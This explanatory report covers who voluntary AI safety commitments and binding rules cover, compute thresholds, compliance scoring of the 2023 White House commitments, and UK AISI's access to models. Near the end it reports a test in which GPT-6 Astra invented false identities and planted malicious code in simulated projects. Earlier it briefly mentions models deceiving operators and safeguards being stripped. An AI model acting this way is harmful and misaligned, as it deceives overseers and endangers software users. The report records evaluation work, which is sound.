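# Voluntary agreements and binding rules for frontier AI developers: who each one covers

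## How an agreement or a rule decides who is covered

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts their number in the United States at five to ten. Their models can write software and work through problems in biology, and the same abilities could help someone attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. Researchers also worry that a sufficiently advanced model might deceive the people who run it.

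Since 2023 governments have tried to reduce these risks by asking developers to make safety promises and by passing laws and issuing orders. The promises cover only the few large companies that make them. Most binding rules on frontier AI also leave out smaller developers, by setting a numerical threshold in the text, although people often assume that laws cover everyone. Who a scheme covers depends on how it is designed, and the parts are much the same from one scheme to the next.

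### Promises, rules and the forms in between

A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that a company chooses to make to a government. It carries no penalty of its own, so a company that breaks it can be punished only if another law covers the conduct. A binding rule is a duty that a law or order places on everyone who meets its conditions, with a penalty for breach.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues treat whether measures are voluntary or binding as a key difference between jurisdictions that regulate AI companies, and they see merit in both approaches. Voluntary measures let companies try different ways to reach the same goal, and countries with very different legal systems can adopt them. But without a penalty, a company may decline to join, join and do nothing, or do only part of what it promised in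 a way no outsider can check. Even a well-meaning company can struggle to make progress, because some measures only work if suppliers and competitors also act, and a promise is less likely than a law to change a whole market.

Several arrangements combine voluntary and binding elements. In a signed testing agreement, a company and a government institute set the terms on which the institute may examine a model, often before its release. Signing is voluntary, and the consequences of a breach depend on the text. When a code of practice is attached to a law, the law imposes the duty and the company chooses only how to prove compliance. The European Union has such a code. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer that follows an officially approved code can use it to show compliance. A developer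 that does not follow the code has the same duties but must show compliance by other means, and the Commission warns that it may face more requests for information.

A safe harbour is legal protection for a company that follows a stated voluntary course. American children's privacy law already has one. Some writers would go further by creating a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that writes rules for its members under a public supervisor. An article in Lawfare explains that such rules have the force of law for members, who can appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The article proposes placing all frontier developers under the body's rules, so little in its version is voluntary.

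Breaking even a plain promise can have indirect consequences for a developer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business conduct, and Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the agency could act against a developer that publicly adopts safety principles and then ignores them. The FTC has already acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. Vague wording makes such a case harder. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, the FTC also cannot obtain monetary penalties for a first violation of the relevant section of the law. A government buyer can also write a promise into a purchase contract, and a company that publicly breaks its word may damage its reputation.

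### Developer, model, duty

An agreement or rule sets which developers it covers, which of their models it covers, and which duties apply. A voluntary agreement covers a model if the developer has signed it and the model falls within the scope clause, the text that defines what is covered. A binding rule covers a model if the developer is within the jurisdiction and either the model or the developer exceeds a numerical threshold, such as a set amount of yearly revenue or of computation used in training.

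A list of signatories shows which developers have joined an agreement, but not which of their models it covers. Suppose the scope clause covers only models more powerful than any yet released by anyone. On the day of signing, the agreement covers no model already released, and a signatory that trails the leaders could release new models for years without any of them being covered. If the clause instead covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, it applies to that company's next improvement.

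Binding rules have the same structure, so a developer can be within a rule's jurisdiction but have no model above its threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* shows that when legislators combine several tests, it matters whether they join them with "or" or "and." A rule could cover models that pass a computation threshold *or* perform as well as models that do. The second test widens coverage, so that the rule still applies if better methods produce a dangerous model with little computation. If the rule instead covers models that pass the threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, coverage is narrower, and developers with modest budgets stay exempt as the price of computing falls. The two rules might cover exactly the same models when adopted, but could cover very different ones ten years later.

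Duties can differ between companies under the same scheme. Wang and colleagues give the example of a promise to protect model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, which means a great deal for a company that trains its own models and very little for one that mostly builds products on other companies' models. They recommend that governments fit commitments to a company's place in the supply chain. Legislators can also vary duties deliberately, for instance by requiring documentation from every developer and tests for severe risk only from the largest. They can excuse a developer that publishes its weights from part of the paperwork. A company covered by a law may therefore have to do anything from filling in a form to running a full programme of risk assessment.

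### Five ways in, and who each leaves out

Invitation is the most selective way to bring developers into a scheme. Officials choose which companies to ask, and may leave out developers such as young companies, foreign ones, or perhaps a laboratory whose importance they have not yet noticed. The agreement does not explicitly exclude these developers, and usually no document explains why they were not invited.

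With open signature, any developer that accepts the terms can sign, so each developer, rather than the host, decides whether it is covered. The agreement then misses developers that decline and small teams that never hear of it or have nobody to handle it. Here too, the gap doesn't appear in the written terms. It is worse in one respect, because a developer that intends to skimp on precautions has the most reason not to sign.

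A compute threshold excludes developers whose models took less computation to train than a stated figure. Because the exclusion is written into the rule, legislators have to defend it and critics can attack it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) regard excluding these developers as an advantage. Computation costs money, so the threshold spares smaller developers and directs attention to the best-funded ones. They defend it as an initial filter, a low-effort way to find models that deserve a closer look, but they do not want it to determine by itself which precautions a developer must take.

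A compute threshold can miss small but highly capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. It could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but they think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations commonly used in American proposals. A fixed threshold can also cover too many developers, because as hardware gets cheaper, developers with smaller budgets can reach it.

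Revenue thresholds sort companies by size and again explicitly exempt those below the figure. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) caution against generic measures of company size, because small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and note that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by head count. Such measures can also cover a very large firm from another industry that is only trying out AI.

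Ball and Ramakrishnan want to keep the focus on companies but measure them by their spending. In their sample wording, a rule would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on research and development of advanced AI. This would cover a rich new laboratory with almost nothing to sell, which a revenue test would miss. Smaller companies would still be exempt, because Ball and Ramakrishnan want to spare start-ups the burden and reserve scarce regulatory staff for the frontier.

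Designation lets a regulator name a model or developer that numerical thresholds don't cover. Bommasani and colleagues describe how European law allows this, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A panel of scientists can also alert the regulator. Although the criteria are written down, designation leaves out any model or developer the regulator has not yet examined, even if nobody decided to exclude it. Much the same happens when an agreement covers only those invited to join.

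The difference between written and unwritten omissions is less clear in practice than on paper. Bommasani and colleagues note that under an earlier AI policy in New York, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many concluded that they had no obligations. A threshold works only if someone outside the company can check the number, and if the number is available before the duties it triggers need to apply. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but it learns how many users the model has only after release, which is too late for any duty about how to choose the training data.

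### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It measures the amount of work done, not the speed of the computer. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, completes about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 such chips would need a week to reach 10^25.

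For language models there is a short approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) that are active for each token. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the calculation to find out how each parameter should change takes roughly four more.

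Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This longer run exceeds a threshold of 10^25, which one major law uses, while the shorter run stays below it. A model of this size would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach a threshold of 10^26.

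For sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, N counts only the active parameters. The European Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token, so N is the total. A sparse model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time, would have the same N as the model above.

Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Whichever method they use, the Commission accepts an estimate accurate to within 30%. That margin is generous near a threshold, because a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 could have a true figure of 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

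Deciding which computation to count is harder than doing the multiplication. The Commission wants developers to include the computation used to generate any private synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The total excludes failed experiments. It also excludes the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, so the smaller model's total may omit much of the computation behind its ability.

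Heim and Koessler would count only the computing used in pre-training, the long first run on a very large body of data, because in 2024 the later stages usually added only about 1%. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10% to 20%, and many observers expected the share to rise. By then developers had also built reasoning models, which improve when they get more computing time to work on an answer. Measures of training compute do not include that time. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), thresholds set before these models existed would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use training compute alone.

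Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a sharp threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it. The developer in the example could end its run at 16 trillion tokens and remain under 10^25. This worries Heim and Koessler less, because a model that gets less training with the same method will generally be less capable, and so less dangerous. Their argument holds as long as the method stays the same.

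## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety promises to President Biden's administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

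Companies joined by invitation. The July fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions a May meeting between the President, the Vice President and the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four companies signed two months later, along with three others. The fact sheet gives no criterion for choosing the seven, but the choice was reasonable for the frontier at the time. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments from the Center for a New American Security, Tim Fist judged that the seven included most of the companies with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier models.

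The September group is more mixed. Nvidia mainly designs chips, Scale AI prepares training data for other companies, and Adobe and Salesforce sell software. None of the 16 is Chinese, and neither the French developer Mistral nor Elon Musk's xAI is among them. *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (Fortune, 2023), an Associated Press report of the July signing, mentions upstart competitors' worry that the regulation then under discussion would favour rich first movers because compliance is expensive. The commitments did not cover uninvited companies or their models, so those companies avoided that expense.

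### The eight promises

The companies first promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They would use their own staff and outside experts to examine biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and governments, to guard unreleased model weights against theft and insiders, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The fifth promise was to make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, for instance by watermarking. The sixth was to publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and their safety test results. The last two were broad promises to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change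 and cancer.

The promise about weights covers only unreleased weights, so it does not restrict a company that wants to publish them. According to the fact sheet, the companies agreed that weights should be released only when the developer intends it and has considered the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments". Meta, one of the signatories, had released Llama 2 a few days earlier, and within a day of that release somebody had posted a version of one variant without its safeguards. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* also lists open-sourcing as a notable omission, along with principles for deciding whether to release a model at all.

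The commitments have no end date, but the companies stated that they "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, describes the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and it promises new laws, so its drafters probably expected the commitments to be fairly short-lived. But the clause does not specify whose regulations would count, or whether a law on one of the eight subjects would end the commitment on that subject alone. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments survived when the government rescinded Biden's executive order of October 2023. No authority is responsible for declaring them over, and a company that stopped following them could argue that a law somewhere had already replaced them.

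### Which models the commitments cover

Five of the eight promises apply only to models "in scope". They cover red-teaming, model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, watermarking and public reports. The other three, on sharing information, societal research and AI for public benefit, apply to a signatory whatever it builds. Most of the promises an outsider might want to check are therefore made only for models in scope.

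In July the clause limited these promises to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one had to surpass. Fist noted at once that the commitments did not apply to systems that were only as capable as GPT-4 or less capable. To him, they also seemed to miss narrow systems, such as a tool built only for chemistry. He thought this gap was hard to avoid because far more organisations can build narrow systems than frontier ones.

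The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) replaced the industry frontier as the benchmark with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

Both versions contain the word "current", which could mean current on the day of signing or current on the day a model comes out. The first reading fixes the threshold, while the second lets it move as models improve. An invented example shows how much the choice of reading matters. Suppose that, on a scale of general capability, the industry's best released model scores 80 at signing and a signatory's own best scores 60. The signatory first releases a new flagship that scores 70, then a cheaper version of it that scores 65. Two years later, when the industry's best scores 95, the signatory releases a flagship that scores 85.

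| Release | July wording, fixed line | July wording, moving line | September wording, fixed line | September wording, moving line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship at 70 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Cheaper version at 65 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Later flagship at 85 | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

If the line moves with the frontier, the July wording never covers a company whose models always trail the best ones already released, however dangerous those models become. If the line is fixed, the wording covers more models every year as more developers pass GPT-4. The list of named models slightly favours the fixed reading, but the phrase "any currently released models" fits either.

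The September wording covers more models than the July wording in nearly every case, except when a company holds back its best model. The September threshold is the most advanced model the company has produced, whether or not it released that model. If a developer keeps a very strong model in-house and releases a weaker one that still beats everything on the market, the July wording covers the release, but the September wording does not if its threshold rises as the company produces stronger models.

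Under either version, the company judges whether a model is "overall more powerful", because the commitments contain no benchmark or compute figure and name no one else to decide. It is unclear, for example, whether they cover a model that writes much better code than its predecessor but slightly worse essays.

The September text also loosened the duties. Red-teamers now had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy laws, other regulations and companies' contractual obligations. A new sentence in the preamble recognised that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI. This makes sense for Scale AI or Salesforce, since much of the July text has little to do with their business, but any company could also cite it as a reason for doing less.

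It is unclear whether the first seven companies ever adopted the September wording. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" when the second group joined, which could suggest a single text for everyone. But the September document does not mention the July one, and no public statement seems to show the original signatories accepting the change. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, where the company reproduces its commitments, still had the July clause in April 2024. The safest reading is that both versions have been in force at the same time, and that the one covering more models applies to the second group, most of which were further from the frontier.

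### The checks after one year

The White House did not set up any way to monitor the commitments, so journalists and researchers did the checking. For the first anniversary, in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and asked outside researchers for their views. All the companies except Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of technical work, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws and public reporting. One of the experts she quoted, Merve Hickok of the University of Michigan, thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI (Hindi, 2024, *Hickok: Tech companies 'nowhere near' developing safe and trustworthy AI*).

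Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same summer, gives more specific examples of how a company can keep such a promise and achieve little. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments. Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but those run by Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. Stein-Perlman thought that even a bounty with large exclusions arguably satisfied the commitment because it was so vague.

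Transformer had a clearer case on self-replication, which the White House text lists by name. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which one could regard as a precursor. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. Even if true, that would be hard to call a breach, because the promise to red-team sets no minimum time or standard.

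The companies assessed themselves more favorably. In November 2024, Miller collected updates from the seven original signatories for *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (2024). All seven reported internal and external testing before release, though Inflection gave only a short statement from its chief executive. Biden's adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, had said in September that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report with each major new system. Miller noticed that none of the companies used the word "audit". The updates were the companies' own descriptions of their work, and Miller's article includes no independent verification of them.

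### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues made the fullest assessment. They split the eight promises into 30 indicators based on the wording of the commitments, with two to seven per promise. The promise on model weights, for example, has three indicators: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. They scored each of the 16 companies one or zero on every indicator, giving 480 scores in total.

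A company scored one on an indicator only if its own public documents, available by 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports, policies and model documentation, and used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and all four discussed the disagreements.

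The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but it is weaker than it sounds, because two people giving ones at random 53% of the time, the final share of ones, would agree on about half the scores. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. They are probably right, because it is difficult to decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team.

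The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

The averages for each promise differ even more:

| Promise | Limited by the scope clause? | Average score |
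|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Yes | 92% |
| Public reporting | Yes | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | No | 55% |
| Information sharing | No | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Yes | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | No | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Yes | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Yes | 17% or 23% |

The score for watermarking is high partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The four watermarking indicators are worth four points, as many as Apple earned in total. Information sharing also looks better than it was, because every company got a point for belonging to a consortium run by a government standards agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through testing agreements they signed in 2024.

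Buchanan's claim about published reports is only partly correct. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. The commitment also asks companies to report safety evaluations, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for doing so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered all the listed risks, which is consistent with Stein-Perlman's complaint about Microsoft and Meta.

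The table has two figures for the security of weights because the paper contains both. Its abstract gives 17%, while its results section and tables give 22.9%. They differ because the paper treats Palantir inconsistently. In the tables Palantir meets all three indicators on weights, but the introduction lists it among 11 companies that meet none. Changing those three scores to zero lowers 22.9% to 16.7%. It also lowers Palantir's overall result from 14 of 30 indicators to 11, or 36.7%, the figure in the text.

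Scale AI has a smaller discrepancy, with 36.7% in the text and 40% in the tables. Adobe's 36.7% is the same in both places. The averages for the groups of companies match the tables, so the tables are probably the better guide, though the text also denies that any company got full marks on weights. On either count this is the lowest-scoring promise. (The version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings also puts the overall mean at 54% in its abstract, not 53%.)

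### What the scores measure

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but a company may have done the work without publishing it. Amazon and Microsoft got no point for external red-teaming, although both told Miller that they did it. Only the sixth promise required publication. Companies may have good reason not to describe in detail how they secure model weights, since this could help a thief. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three indicators for weight security, so some openness is possible. Meta's zero is especially hard to interpret, because Meta publishes the weights of its main models and the promise covers only unreleased ones.

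The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers point out that its end-to-end encryption hides child sexual exploitation from detection. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding reports of flaws, a few months after Stein-Perlman had criticised its bounty for excluding its models. The company may have changed its practice, or the indicators may be easier to satisfy than he thought they should be.

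Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, affects a company's total more than twice as much as red-teaming, which has three. This favours companies that write things down. If each of the eight promises counts equally instead, the overall average falls to 49%, but the same six companies still score highest.

A more serious problem is that the study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. It has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. Both of the main groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because their business practices already suited the promises. Companies also had their own reasons to do some of what they promised. Even in 2023, as Fist noted, a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and its owner would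 want to protect it with or without the commitments. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly so that outsiders can see what they did differently. Anthropic already maintains a page that matches its actions to its commitments, though it is the company's own account.

### Inflection and the gap between the groups

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, predicts a company's score better than its date of signing does. The six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Most members received a point for belonging to the forum, because it shares information on risks, but one point out of 30 accounts for little of the gap.

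The six members are all of the July signatories except Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi. Inflection scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed two months later, so signing early evidently did not guarantee a high score.

Company size does not explain the scores well either. Apple, Nvidia, IBM, Adobe and Salesforce are all very large, and none scored above 53.3%. Anthropic, then far smaller than any of them, scored 80.0%. A small company may well have fewer people to write public reports, and Inflection, Cohere and Stability AI all scored below average, but Anthropic shows that a young company can score well if safety is central to how it presents itself.

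Business model fits the scores better. The top six all train large general-purpose models and offer them to the public or to many business customers, which is the kind of work the commitments describe. Palantir and Salesforce mostly apply AI to other things. But Cohere also trains and sells its own models, and it scored only 43%. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, so the company that researchers scored in December was very different from the one that had signed. A single exception is too little evidence to separate these explanations with much confidence.

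The scope clause also makes Inflection's score harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave it zero on all three red-teaming indicators, but its new chief executive told Miller that the company was continuing with "internal and external red-teaming". If the July wording still applied to Inflection, and its models never passed the industry frontier, the commitments did not require it to red-team them or publish the results. The researchers asked all 30 questions about every signatory, so Inflection may have lost some points for not doing things it never promised to do.

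## The Bletchley Park testing agreement of 2023 and the UK's access to models

The British government wanted access to the models themselves, which none of the eight White House promises offered. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street (Perrigo, *Ground zero for AI safety*, 2025). On 12 June, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak announced that the three companies had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He hoped the access would help a new £100 million government taskforce build better tests.

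"Early" access suggests that officials see a model before the public does. A company could give "priority" access to a model that is already on sale, for instance by letting officials use it more heavily than ordinary customers. The "or" between the two terms seems to let each company choose which kind to give. Sunak did not specify which models he meant, when officials would get them, or whether they could do more than type in questions. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), published a week later, said it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

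### What the Bletchley statement says

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies discussed testing, and the UK government published the chair's statement of the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

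This list matches the frontier developers of the time better than the White House's list does. It adds Mistral and xAI, both founded that year, and leaves out companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. It also leaves out Cohere, China and every Chinese developer. Neither document gives a criterion for inclusion.

The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They acknowledged that these risks need rigorous assessment before and after a model's release. Under the statement, developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests, and governments have a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place. The governments also plan to invest in testing and share results where they safely can.

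The UK makes the most definite commitment in the statement. It had launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the institute's first milestone was to be ready to assess models due for release in 2024. No named company promises to give UK AISI any model. The statement does not define "frontier AI" or "next generation", or specify how long testers should have or what happens if a test goes badly.

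In one clause, governments recognise a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries" and plan to share the results with countries where those models will be used. Read literally, this makes Britain mainly responsible for evaluating models from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, while France is mainly responsible for Mistral's and the US for those of nearly every other company on the list. The statement adds that governments elsewhere keep their responsibility to protect their own citizens, so the UK could still ask for access to American models. But an American company could reasonably conclude from the whole document that its main duty was to its own government.

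The UK government described the result in stronger terms in a press release from the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, which announced that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan". Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test models before and after release. In the same press release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited about the new institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned handing over a model. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said there that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

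### Politico's report and the dispute over it

In April 2024 Politico reported that the agreement was not working. According to a summary of the findings in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to models before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first.

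Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction. He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", but added that Anthropic was working with UK AISI on how to do it. Other people at the companies worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed releases.

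Clegg's explanation is close to how the Bletchley statement divides work by country, although the reporters he was talking to believed Meta had promised more. Neither he nor Clark seems to have replied that there was no promise.

The Center for AI Safety concluded that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. Some readers replied that there had been no commitment to break, and one suspected that the story had been exaggerated as it was repeated. On another forum, a commentator looked for the agreement described in newspapers and found the Bletchley statement, which they noted contains no promise to submit future models to UK AISI. Another commentator relayed private claims from people at UK AISI and one of the companies that Politico's article was very wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early.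 But another participant remembered hearing from people at UK AISI, among others, that companies had made such commitments.

The newsletter's writers then revised their opening paragraph. One defender of the newsletter replied that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and violated its spirit, since they did not dispute its existence when reporters called. The defender also cited a press report from the summit that Sunak had spoken of companies agreeing to "deepen" the access they already gave his taskforce. The companies' silence is weak evidence, though, because a company negotiating terms with UK AISI would have good reason not to contradict the Prime Minister in public.

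Even the accounts that assume companies promised pre-release access to their models differ on which companies did so. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, attributes the promise to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and dates it to before the summit.

| Developer | Sunak's June 2023 announcement | Bletchley statement | Promise according to the Ada Lovelace Institute | Gave pre-release access by April 2024, according to Politico |
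|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Named | Named | Named (as Google) | Yes |
| OpenAI | Named | Named | Named | No |
| Anthropic | Named | Named | Named | No |
| Microsoft | Not named | Named | Named | Unclear |
| Meta | Not named | Named | Not named | No |
| Amazon, Inflection, Mistral, xAI | Not named | Named | Not named | Unclear |

The Bletchley statement contains no request for models, so a developer could not break it by withholding one. Sunak also did not include Meta in his June announcement, which gives Meta a good defence. OpenAI and Anthropic have a weaker defence. If Politico was right, they had not given the institute early access ten months after Sunak announced that they would, and they would have to rely on having given "priority" access to models already released.

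Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies promised more in private, or whether some were sharing models without Politico's sources knowing. UK AISI announced its first published results in *Our fourth progress report* in May 2024. They came from tests of publicly available models that April. This fits with the institute having had little access to models before release, but it may also have kept the results of earlier tests confidential.

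### The case against testing without legal powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its article that same month. Some of its criticisms concern the tests themselves and would apply even if every company had cooperated. A developer can train a model on the questions that testers will use, or steer testers towards tests it expects the model to pass. Small later changes can also remove a model's safeguards, so the version UK AISI examines may behave differently from the one the public gets. A model's safety also depends partly on the product built around it and the people who use it, which nobody can observe in a laboratory.

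UK AISI could test a model only if the company agreed, and even then it usually just sent prompts through the company's online interface, without seeing the training data. It had no authority to delay a release or attach conditions to one. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to a system in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own medicines and no regulator could refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to create powers to compel access to models, training data and documentation, and to block releases that appeared too unsafe. It suggested the UK could make this access a condition of operating in its market of nearly 70 million people.

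Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* notes that UK AISI does not formally label systems "safe" or "unsafe". Its tests could therefore work as the institute described and still leave a minister with no way to act on an alarming result.

### Whose models the UK has tested

Access improved soon after Politico's report, without any new law. The UK and the United States had signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 to develop tests together (UK government, *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety*, 2024). Late that year, the two countries' institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, after both companies had signed testing agreements with the American institute. Two of the three companies that Politico had criticised were now cooperating. The joint reports did not cover a model from Meta or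 any other company in the Bletchley statement.

In 2025 the UK government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The agreements covered public services and investment as well as safety, and they did not give UK AISI a legal right of access to any model. The institute continued to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic that year, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

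By 2026 UK AISI had better access to models than any other government outside the United States. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only non-American government body to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

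UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Astra invented false identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, and touched no real systems. UK AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off to see what the model would do without them. Ordinary customers cannot switch off these filters, so in this case at least, UK AISI had more than the plain interface access that the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained about in 2024.

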